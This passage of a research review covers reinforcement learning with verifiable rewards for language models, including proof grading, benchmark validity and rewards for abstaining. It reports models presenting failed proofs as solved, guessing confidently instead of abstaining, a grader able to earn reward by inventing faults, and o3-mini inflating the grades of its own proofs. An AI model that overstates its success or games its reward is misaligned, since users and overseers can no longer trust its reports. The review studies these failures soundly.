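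*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for much longer than usual and reports that it found strategies the base model could not reach "even under extensive sampling". Tu and colleagues note in a review that the method controls how far the model drifts from a reference copy, periodically resets that copy, and produced its largest gains where the base model had been weakest. They also cite training that targets pass@k directly, by rewarding success across a set of attempts, and training that gives extra reward to correct but unlikely solutions. Both reportedly produce gains that are hard to match by sampling the base model more.

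The Nemotron model in the first table was trained with ProRL, so ProRL's improvement held up in an independent re-run. The model scored 33.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 24.1% for its starting model. These pass@1 scores confirm a real gain but don't show that the ability was new. A later version scored 6 points higher than the first on AIME 2024 but 1 point lower on AIME 2025. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledges that after thousands of steps, ProRL's gains shrank and the model sometimes got worse. It proposes sampling more attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues had tried this on a small scale, increasing attempts from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

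The arithmetic experiment gives some independent evidence that training added new ability. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the base model. More attempts might have closed the gap, since 16 is far fewer than 256. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its own best-of-16 score from before training.

These findings are compatible if the outcome depends on how long the model is trained and how well pretraining covered the subject. Short runs on familiar mathematics mostly make a model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. Longer runs, or rewards that give more weight to rare successes, may enable it to solve new ones, especially in subjects that pretraining covered poorly. Most of this dispute rests on results from familiar mathematics benchmarks, which may therefore be among the worst places to look for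 new ability, as Cheng and colleagues' comparison of six domains also suggested. Yue and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether models given much larger training runs would overtake their base models.

### Practising on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, took a different approach and deliberately trained models on the test. If practising the exact test questions helps no more than practising other questions, they argue, the test can no longer distinguish a model that generalizes well from one that does not. They express the difference as the Oracle Performance Gap:

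gap = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) ÷ score after training on the test set

Both scores come from the test set. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentages.

| Benchmark | Before | 10% of the training set | Whole training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
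| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 |

The gap was close to zero on all three, and also with another algorithm, with a Llama model, and on questions from medicine and logic. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on MATH, it was about 35%. That contrast is less informative than it looks, because SFT lowered the model's score, to 42.0% after training on the training set and to 64.2% even after training on the test set.

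Chen and colleagues treat a gap near zero as a fault in the benchmark, but successful learning would produce the same result. A student who has mastered algebra gains little from seeing the exam questions beforehand. The results with less training data help distinguish these explanations. On MATH and DeepScaler, training on a tenth of the problems produced over 90% of the gain, which suggests that training elicited ability the model already had. On GSM8K, a tenth produced about 0.4 of the 3.3 points gained, so the model seems to have learned something from the rest.

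A gap near zero may also depend on stopping early. Chen and colleagues trained for five passes through the data and kept the version with the best validation score. Yue and colleagues trained on Omni-MATH for much longer. After 150 steps, or about 10 passes, their model had a pass@1 of 26.1% on the problems it had practised and 25.1% on the test problems. After 450 steps, or about 29 passes, it had 42.5% and 28.3%. The later training therefore raised the score by about 16 points on the practised problems but only about 3 on the test problems. Most of that gain was specific to the practised problems, so the training score overstated the improvement on new ones.

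Chen and colleagues also tested for weaknesses that ordinary scores hide, in one case by rewriting MATH problems around made-up rules. One problem changes the formula for counting a number's divisors so that it adds terms instead of multiplying them, which makes the answer for 12 five instead of six. The model didn't apply the new rule and answered six. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. MATH evidently doesn't measure the ability to reason from an unfamiliar premise, which is a case of construct underrepresentation. But the researchers did not test the untrained model on the rewritten problems, so the result can't show that training caused or worsened the weakness.

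Their experiment on difficulty is hard to interpret. Training the larger model on the hardest of five levels raised its score by 12 points on the problems it had practised but by only 2.5 on new problems of the same level. The same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 3 points on the practised problems and 25 on the new ones. The researchers used scores on these new problems to choose which version of each model to report, so the gains on them are less reliable.

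The study's best evidence of narrow learning comes from training on similar problems and testing on increasingly different ones. Chen and colleagues used a language-encoding program to place about 45,000 problems by meaning, and trained on 2,000 from the middle of one cluster. They then tested the model on 80 problems from each of five bands at increasing distances. The changes in accuracy below are in percentage points, relative to the untrained model.

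| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

With 80 problems per band, the losses at the far end amount to two or three problems and could be chance. The steady decline in both models is harder to attribute to chance. Even the farthest problems had stored answers that a program could check, so the gain shrank within the kind of task that the reward could grade.

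## Correct answers and valid proofs

Mathematicians expect a solution to include an argument that establishes the final answer, and a problem that begins "Prove that" requires only the argument. Researchers can therefore test directly for construct underrepresentation by grading the proofs of models that do well on final answers.

In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) ran this test with the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems worth seven points each. Students qualify for it partly through AIME. The first models were given the problems within hours of the contest's release, so they could not have trained on them. Each model wrote four solutions to every problem. The four graders had all competed for their country at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection. Two of them marked each solution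 independently, with partial credit for real progress.

The researchers also gave language models the marking scheme and a correct solution, and asked them to grade the same solutions. The table gives average totals out of 42 for eight of the eleven models.

| Model | Experts | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
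| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

The original DeepSeek-R1 earned less than 5% of the points, although the related model R1-Zero had reached 77.9% on AIME 2024. Of the four best models, all except Gemini 2.5 Pro came out after the problems were public, and the graders knew which models they were marking.

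The most common error was flawed logic, such as an unjustified step or a crucial claim treated as trivial. Models also tended to repeat the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. They rarely made algebra or arithmetic errors. They nearly always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

Some faults seem to come from answer-graded training. In Problem 5, each number in a row of Pascal's triangle is raised to the power k and the results are added. The task is to find every k for which the sum is divisible by the count of numbers in the row, whichever row is chosen. For the row 1, 2, 1, the sums for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 6, 10 and 18, and only 6 and 18 are divisible by 3. A few checks like these suggest the right answer, all even numbers, which would be enough for full marks if only the answer were graded. A proof has to cover every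 row, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. QwQ reached the right answer but then concluded that the answer had to be a single integer and gave "2" in a box. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training in which a program reads the answer from such a box.

That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test any model before and after verifiable-reward training. USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so some of the gap reflects difficulty rather than the demand for proof. The study is good evidence that answer-only contests were a narrow test of mathematical reasoning in early 2025, but it provides much less evidence about whether training had made them narrower.

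### Scoring the answer and the reasoning together

A comparison of one model before and after training suggests the opposite. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If four of eight attempts reach the right answer but only one does so by sound reasoning, Pass@1 is 50% and CoT-Pass@1 is 12.5%. For K = 2, the figures are 79% and 25%.

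The researchers compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards. When only final answers were graded, the base model caught up once both models had many attempts, as in the repeated-sampling experiments of Yue and colleagues. When the reasoning was graded too, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The benefit was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, another contest set, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

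Wen and colleagues show mathematically that a reward based only on the final answer can still improve a model's reasoning when sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to lead to the right answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning does so 30% of the time. The mean reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and its standard deviation is 0.49. The average advantage under GRPO is then (0.9 − 0.42) ÷ 0.49 = +0.97 for sound attempts and (0.3 − 0.42) ÷ 0.49 = −0.24 for unsound ones.

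However, training favours sound reasoning only indirectly, and this effect weakens as more answers become correct. In this example, 57% of the rewarded attempts are still unsound. Once almost every answer to a question is right, the rewards hardly differ, so training does little to remove the remaining flaws. Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeated the training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

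Wen and colleagues measured how much training improved reasoning, while Petrov and colleagues measured how well models performed, so both results can hold. Training can make sound reasoning much more common on AIME problems and still leave a model unable to write a complete proof for a harder contest. The two studies also applied different standards. An AIME solution needs enough correct reasoning to reach a number, while a USAMO grader deducts points for a missing case. Experts graded the USAMO proofs, whereas Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning.

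The choice of judge is the main reason for caution. When o3-mini graded its own USAMO proofs, it gave them about 22 times as many points as the experts did. The comparison could still be fair if the judge were equally lenient to both models, but not if it favoured the trained model's orderly style. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution, found that the trained model still scored highly when every verdict had to be favourable, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Yue and colleagues had found no such advantage for a trained model when they read solutions to a few hard AIME problems themselves. There is good evidence that answer-graded training improves reasoning on contest problems, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

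In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should always examine a model's steps, because they can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model searched for a solution, recognized a familiar pattern or recalled the answer. Examining the steps and training a model to write better ones both require a dependable way to grade them.

### How proofs became gradable

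One way is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program can check every step. The program then serves as the verifier, and training rewards the proofs it accepts. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this method. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a language model translated about a million problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on. Mistranslations did little harm, because a wrong translation is still a precise statement for the system to work on. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that AlphaProof and a geometry system together came within one point of a gold medal at the 2024 IMO. That was the year before the USAMO test, so the gap Petrov and colleagues found was specific to language models writing proofs in ordinary prose.

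Even that gap closed quickly. At the 2025 IMO, a few months after the USAMO, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs in ordinary language and reached gold-medal level, with full marks on five of the six problems. Moshkov and colleagues note that two outside researchers, Huang and Yang, reached that level with publicly available models by having the models repeatedly check and revise their own proofs. Some of the earlier shortfall therefore came from how the models were used, since Petrov and colleagues had asked for each proof in a single attempt.

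Ordinary prose has no automatic checker, so developers trained models to do the checking. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how DeepSeek did it. They report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often approved proofs with obvious flaws. To build a better grader, mathematical experts scored sample proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. A model then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score, with this reward:

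reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

The grader could still earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. As rated by that second model, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

They then used the grader as a reward model for a proof writer, which had to assess its own proof as well as write it. If the response had the right format, its reward was:

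reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × score of the self-assessment

The writer scores 0 for a fatally flawed proof that it rates as perfect, 0.24 for the same proof with a correct explanation of the flaws, and 1 for a valid proof that it rates as valid. This scoring addresses the false confidence of the USAMO models. As the writer improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so the researchers had the grader examine each proof many times and kept the lowest score that the second model confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, these scores replaced human labels entirely.

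DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the scores don't rely on the model's own grader, which had supplied its training reward. The results took a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each, followed by up to 16 rounds of revision. The problems were already public when the model attempted them.

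NVIDIA's system took a stricter test at the 2026 IMO, where official graders marked its work on new problems. Moshkov and colleagues had trained one version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model to imitate another model's proofs and criticisms. They had trained a second version by reinforcement learning, using a proof grader modelled on DeepSeek's. The system combined both versions with the original model and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

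Its graders were less reliable than that result suggests. The system's internal grader and a separate jury of models both put the total at about 32. Both gave too much credit for the proofs on Problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each from the official graders. Two graders that make the same mistake can't correct each other, and more checks by either would only make the wrong score look more certain. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites the same failure in systems that revise a proof until their own grader accepts a wrong one. A proof-grading reward covers more of the skill than an answer key does, but it brings back the construct-irrelevant variance that made developers prefer answer keys.

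Human grading is also difficult. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how a team graded models on the 2026 USAMO with a jury of three models, then reviewed every solution by hand. The team had to rewrite most of its initial marking schemes, some of which rejected valid proofs that differed slightly from the expected approach.

A model's score on the 2026 IMO can also depend heavily on the software around it. According to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 in its developer's agent program and 32.0 in AutoFyn, with no change to the model. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems in both kinds of program. The other models did not solve Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs, so better software did not make up for every weakness.

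### From contest problems to open problems

Contest problems, unlike open problems, are known to have solutions that a strong student can find in a few hours. During 2026, AI began to solve famous open problems. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including one that Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, 2026). Gowers noted that almost all of the most famous results so far had disproved a conjecture with a counterexample rather than proved one. He added that language models could also prove difficult statements, and that the line between finding a counterexample and proving a statement is often unclear.

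The autumn's results fit that pattern less well. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version for Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that, on the usual assumptions, no fast algorithm can even slightly beat the standard approximate methods for many optimization problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also made with AI. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which is about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital reported that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team of AI agents that did the work, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

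In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) writes that since the end of July mathematicians have been able to solve some difficult problems, including ones she had tried and failed to solve, with a single prompt to an AI model. Her sample prompt asks the model to keep trying, check its results and supply a Lean certificate.

These results refute the claim that verifiable-reward training leaves models able to produce only final answers. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists entirely of the reasoning that an answer key omits. The results also make the March 2025 scores a poor guide to what the best models can do.

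They do not settle whether training on final answers improves proofs. By 2026, developers could reward proofs directly, using Lean or a trained grader, so the models may have improved at proofs because of that training. OpenAI and Google have disclosed too little about their methods to show which kind of training caused the improvement. If it was rewarding proofs directly, the improvement supports Wei's argument that models improve at whatever developers can check.

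The developers who have published their methods did not rely on answers alone. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, started from a 30-billion-parameter model that was already strong on checkable problems but did not always reason with the rigor of a proof. They fine-tuned it on 338,000 examples, many of them solutions with criticisms and repairs. They then used reinforcement learning in two stages, the first rewarding correct answers and the second rewarding complete proofs, with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the grader. They changed the reward because olympiad solutions often reach the right answer despite hidden gaps or missing cases.

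The resulting model, SU-01, nearly matched Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the strongest model of similar size, on benchmarks with checkable answers. On the proof problems in IMO-ProofBench, it scored 57.6% in a single response, far above other models of its size. Measurement invariance fails here because models with similar answer scores differ greatly at proofs. SU-01 also scored 35 points on the 2026 USAMO when it could check and revise its work, equal to the highest reported human score. The best model in the USAMO test a year earlier earned 12.6 points.

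*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) found a smaller difference of the same kind on logic problems written in ordinary language. Its method rewards a model for steps that a formal checker can verify. With Qwen3-8B, which already answered almost all the problems correctly, the method scored 1.4 and 5.1 points above the best alternatives on two measures of verified proof. A few alternatives had slightly more correct answers, so a benchmark that scored only answers would have ranked them higher.

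There is less evidence that training on answers improves proofs. Wen and colleagues found better reasoning after answer-graded training, but on problems with numerical answers. Huang and Yang showed that publicly available models could write gold-level proofs with enough checking and revision, but nobody outside the companies knows how those models learned to write them. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same problems, rewarding one for answers and the other for proofs. Mathematicians would then grade new proofs from both copies and the original model without knowing which model wrote each proof.

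### Whether solving problems is the goal

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, challenged the use of proofs as a measure. OpenAI had announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow a few days earlier, as Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

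The declaration says that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The sign was reliable because people could rarely solve such a problem without the insight. If an AI system can, the same achievement no longer implies the same understanding, and the test lacks measurement invariance because it does not measure the same construct in human and artificial mathematicians. The medallists also worry that companies racing to announce solutions may leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. In Messick's scheme, this effect of using the measure belongs to the consequential aspect of validity.

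Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people need understanding to work out which questions to ask, so a system that only supplied answers would be less useful than it sounds. In a report that Tao (2026) summarizes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences similarly expects people to remain essential for finding promising questions, providing key ideas and judging whether AI results are reliable.

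Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means, to those who mainly want to understand, and value problems as a means. He did not want to tell the first group, in which he includes himself, that their attitude is wrong. If he is right, mathematical ability is not a single construct that a benchmark can capture, and a proof of a famous conjecture is much closer to what some mathematicians value than to what others value.

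Two other replies appeared together in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded producing papers. He finds it strange to reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

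Doğan's objection concerns who is to blame for the proxy and does not challenge the medallists' distinction. Nguyen's goes further, because if understanding is relative, nobody can say exactly what the proofs fail to measure. Goldberg concedes that mathematicians had never clearly set out their fundamental purpose for themselves. Without an account of that purpose, a test of mathematical understanding would lack the public definition that Cronbach and Meehl required.

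Some evidence so far suggests that AI proofs can contain the kind of idea the medallists hope for. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the AI proof introduces a completely new construction. Researchers could test for understanding more directly by asking a model to explain why a theorem is true, apply the idea to another problem or pose a question that experts find worth pursuing. Mathematicians would have to judge the results and agree on what they were looking for.

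## Declining to answer and following instructions

Most accounts of good reasoning include knowing when one has no answer, but the language models in the 2025 USAMO test rarely acknowledged that a proof had failed. The usual verifiable reward doesn't encourage them to do so, because it scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, guessing scores 0.1 on average, which is better than the 0 for abstaining (declining to answer). If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, guessing averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so abstaining is better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that when a grader gives only 1 or 0, and always gives 0 for abstaining, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. AIME, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified use the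 same grading, so guessing raises a model's scores on them as well as its training reward.

Under GRPO, this incentive leads training to discourage abstaining. If one of eight attempts at a hard question is a lucky guess, five are wrong and two are "I don't know", the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Training therefore discourages each abstention as much as each error.

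### Fewer abstentions on factual questions

Tu and colleagues report a comparison of how often models leave factual questions unanswered, from an experiment that Zeng, Xuan and colleagues describe in *Thinking Out Loud* (2025). The experiment used two sets of short factual questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA, and models had to give their confidence in each answer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 30% of the time has an error of 0.6. Shared questions are those that all the compared models of the same size attempted.

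| Model | Training | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | general assistant | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on reasoning | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | the same SFT, then RL | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | general assistant | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning RL | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

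On SimpleQA, the Skywork model attempted about 2,400 questions that Qwen's assistant model had declined and got 3.2% of them right, which is roughly 80 correct answers and more than 2,300 new errors. Its overall accuracy was 6.8%, compared with 5.3% for the assistant model. It was no more accurate on the questions that both models attempted, so the gain came from guessing more often rather than from knowing more.

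Reinforcement learning was not the main cause, because the SFT model already left only 76 questions unanswered and RL then reduced that to 63. But the SFT model had learned from 800,000 examples written by an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, so it may have copied the habit of answering from a model trained by RL. Neither reasoning model started from Qwen's assistant model, so the table compares two ways of training a base model and doesn't show one model losing a skill. The prompt also asked for a "best guess", which discourages abstaining.

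The results for the DeepSeek pair are more favourable. R1 answered 11.4% of the newly attempted questions correctly, and it was more accurate and better calibrated on the shared ones. R1 differs from V3 in more than the added RL, so the cause is uncertain, but abstentions can evidently fall as knowledge improves. Zeng and colleagues also cite a comparison in which OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, abstained more often than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

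Models' stated confidence often becomes better calibrated even when they abstain less. On AIME, the calibration error was 0.752 for Qwen's assistant model, 0.240 for the SFT model and 0.183 for the RL model. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found better calibration on knowledge questions too, even for some reasoning models that were less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. A user of such a model could ask for a confidence figure and ignore answers below some level, which would partly make up for the model not saying "I don't know". Doubts expressed in the reasoning are a poorer guide. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models and found that training models to think at length made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements often did not predict whether the answer was right.

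### Questions without an answer

A model can also try to answer a question that can't be answered as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, questions nobody can answer yet, and mathematics problems from which the researchers deleted necessary facts. A small language model classifies whether each response abstains, and its labels matched human labels for 88% of a sample.

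The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Larger models abstained no better than smaller ones. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the assistant models they were built from, and they did worse even on mathematics. Developers had trained both by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, so this result provides little evidence about verifiable rewards.

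Only the comparison of successive versions of Tülu 3 isolates the RLVR stage, in which developers rewarded the model for correct mathematics answers and for following checkable instructions. The model abstained less often after that stage. But on questions with missing details, abstention fell most during the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions.

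The models seem to detect some of these problems without acting on them, since their reasoning often expressed uncertainty before they gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt that described when to abstain made the models abstain more often without making them much more likely to refuse questions they should answer. Prompting can therefore recover part of the loss, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it can fix the underlying reasoning about uncertainty.

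More recent models still have the problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models that plan a robot's actions abstain when they should, using 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. The best model abstained 39.0% of the time, and the worst, Qwen 3.5 27B, abstained 9.2% of the time. In the GPT-5.4 family, size made little difference and more reasoning effort reduced abstention. Changing the reasoning effort doesn't change a model's weights, so training can't directly explain that last effect.

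In a controlled experiment reported in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small models by RL with verifiable rewards on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. All four models became less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

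The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 and erases one, and the average of the rest is given. Without the words "starting from 1", many different numbers could have been erased. The reward on unanswerable problems was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percentages.

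| Test | What counts | Ordinary RL | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems | declining | 8 | 85 |
| Unanswerable factual questions | declining | 9 | 99 |
| GSM8K | correct answer | 90 | 85 |
| MATH-500 | correct answer | 72 | 72 |
| AMC 2023 | correct answer | 57 | 50 |

The new reward was as automatic as the old one, since a program only had to look for a fixed phrase. Changing the training problems restored abstention, with some loss of accuracy. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, needed a larger share of unanswerable problems to learn to decline them.

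Song and colleagues infer that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, but the 99% score on factual questions does not establish this. None of those questions had an answer, and all the answerable test questions were mathematics, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. A test that mixed answerable and unanswerable factual questions would expose such a model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) evaluates a similar method on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% are unanswerable. When Song and colleagues checked a sample of the rewritten problems in their training data, about 13% were not valid unanswerable problems, so the reward sometimes penalized a correct answer.

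Their reward still encourages guessing on answerable problems, because a model that says "I don't know" to a solvable problem beyond its ability gets 0. The training teaches a model to notice missing information, which is different from judging how likely its own answer is to be right.

### Rewards for calibrated abstention

To make abstaining worthwhile on hard but answerable questions, developers can penalize errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common scheme in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ. If the chance of being right is p, then

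expected reward for answering = p − λ(1 − p)

This is positive when p is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75% and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Earlier methods used a single penalty or trained a separate model for each penalty. The new method trains one model to follow an explicit confidence target, so users can choose how cautious the model is.

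A fixed penalty for errors can make a model abstain from almost everything. *KARL* (2026) traces this to groups of attempts that contain only errors and abstentions, which are common while a model is still weak. With six errors at −1 and two abstentions at 0, GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each error −0.58. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 leaves these advantages unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion. Every such group pushes the model towards abstaining. Once it abstains in every attempt, the rewards no longer differ and learning stops, even on questions it could have learned to answer.

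Some methods adjust the reward to each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets the reward for abstaining at about 1 minus the estimated chance of success, so the reward is higher for harder questions. It also lowers that reward to discourage models from abstaining too often.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) favours having the model always answer and state its confidence, an approach it credits to earlier work by Damani and colleagues. A simple version, where "correct" is 1 or 0, is

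reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average if it states 10% confidence and −0.63 if it states 90%. Stating the true probability always earns the most on average. The paper also finds that correctness must carry more weight than the confidence term. Otherwise, an unsure model could earn more by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

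Rewarding a model for abstaining can greatly reduce its errors. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. The model could have earned full reward by always abstaining, but it abstained on only 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual benchmark. Its accuracy on the rest was 40.2%, up from 22.3% before training. By these figures, the share of all questions it answered wrongly fell from about three-quarters to 27%, and the share it answered correctly fell to about 18%. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would therefore rank the trained model below the original. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

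Tu and colleagues propose that researchers report three figures with every accuracy score: how many questions each model left unanswered, accuracy on the questions both models attempted, and calibration. In the Qwen comparison, these figures would show that the apparent gain in knowledge came mostly from guessing.

### Following instructions

A reward based only on the final answer also doesn't measure whether the response follows the user's other instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 prompts, each combining a mathematics problem with one to three checkable requirements, such as using only lowercase letters or ending with a particular sentence. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on 50.7% of the prompts.

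Fu and colleagues conclude that both SFT and RL for reasoning make models worse at following instructions, especially when the reasoning is long. DeepScaleR and its starting model differ only in RL training, so their results can be compared directly. DeepScaleR followed all the instructions in 14.5% of prompts, compared with 17.1% for the starting model. This difference is 11 prompts and could be due to chance. Any loss from RL in this case was small, and the starting model was already poor at following instructions. Accuracy on the problems without added requirements rose from 52.9% to 58.1% after RL.

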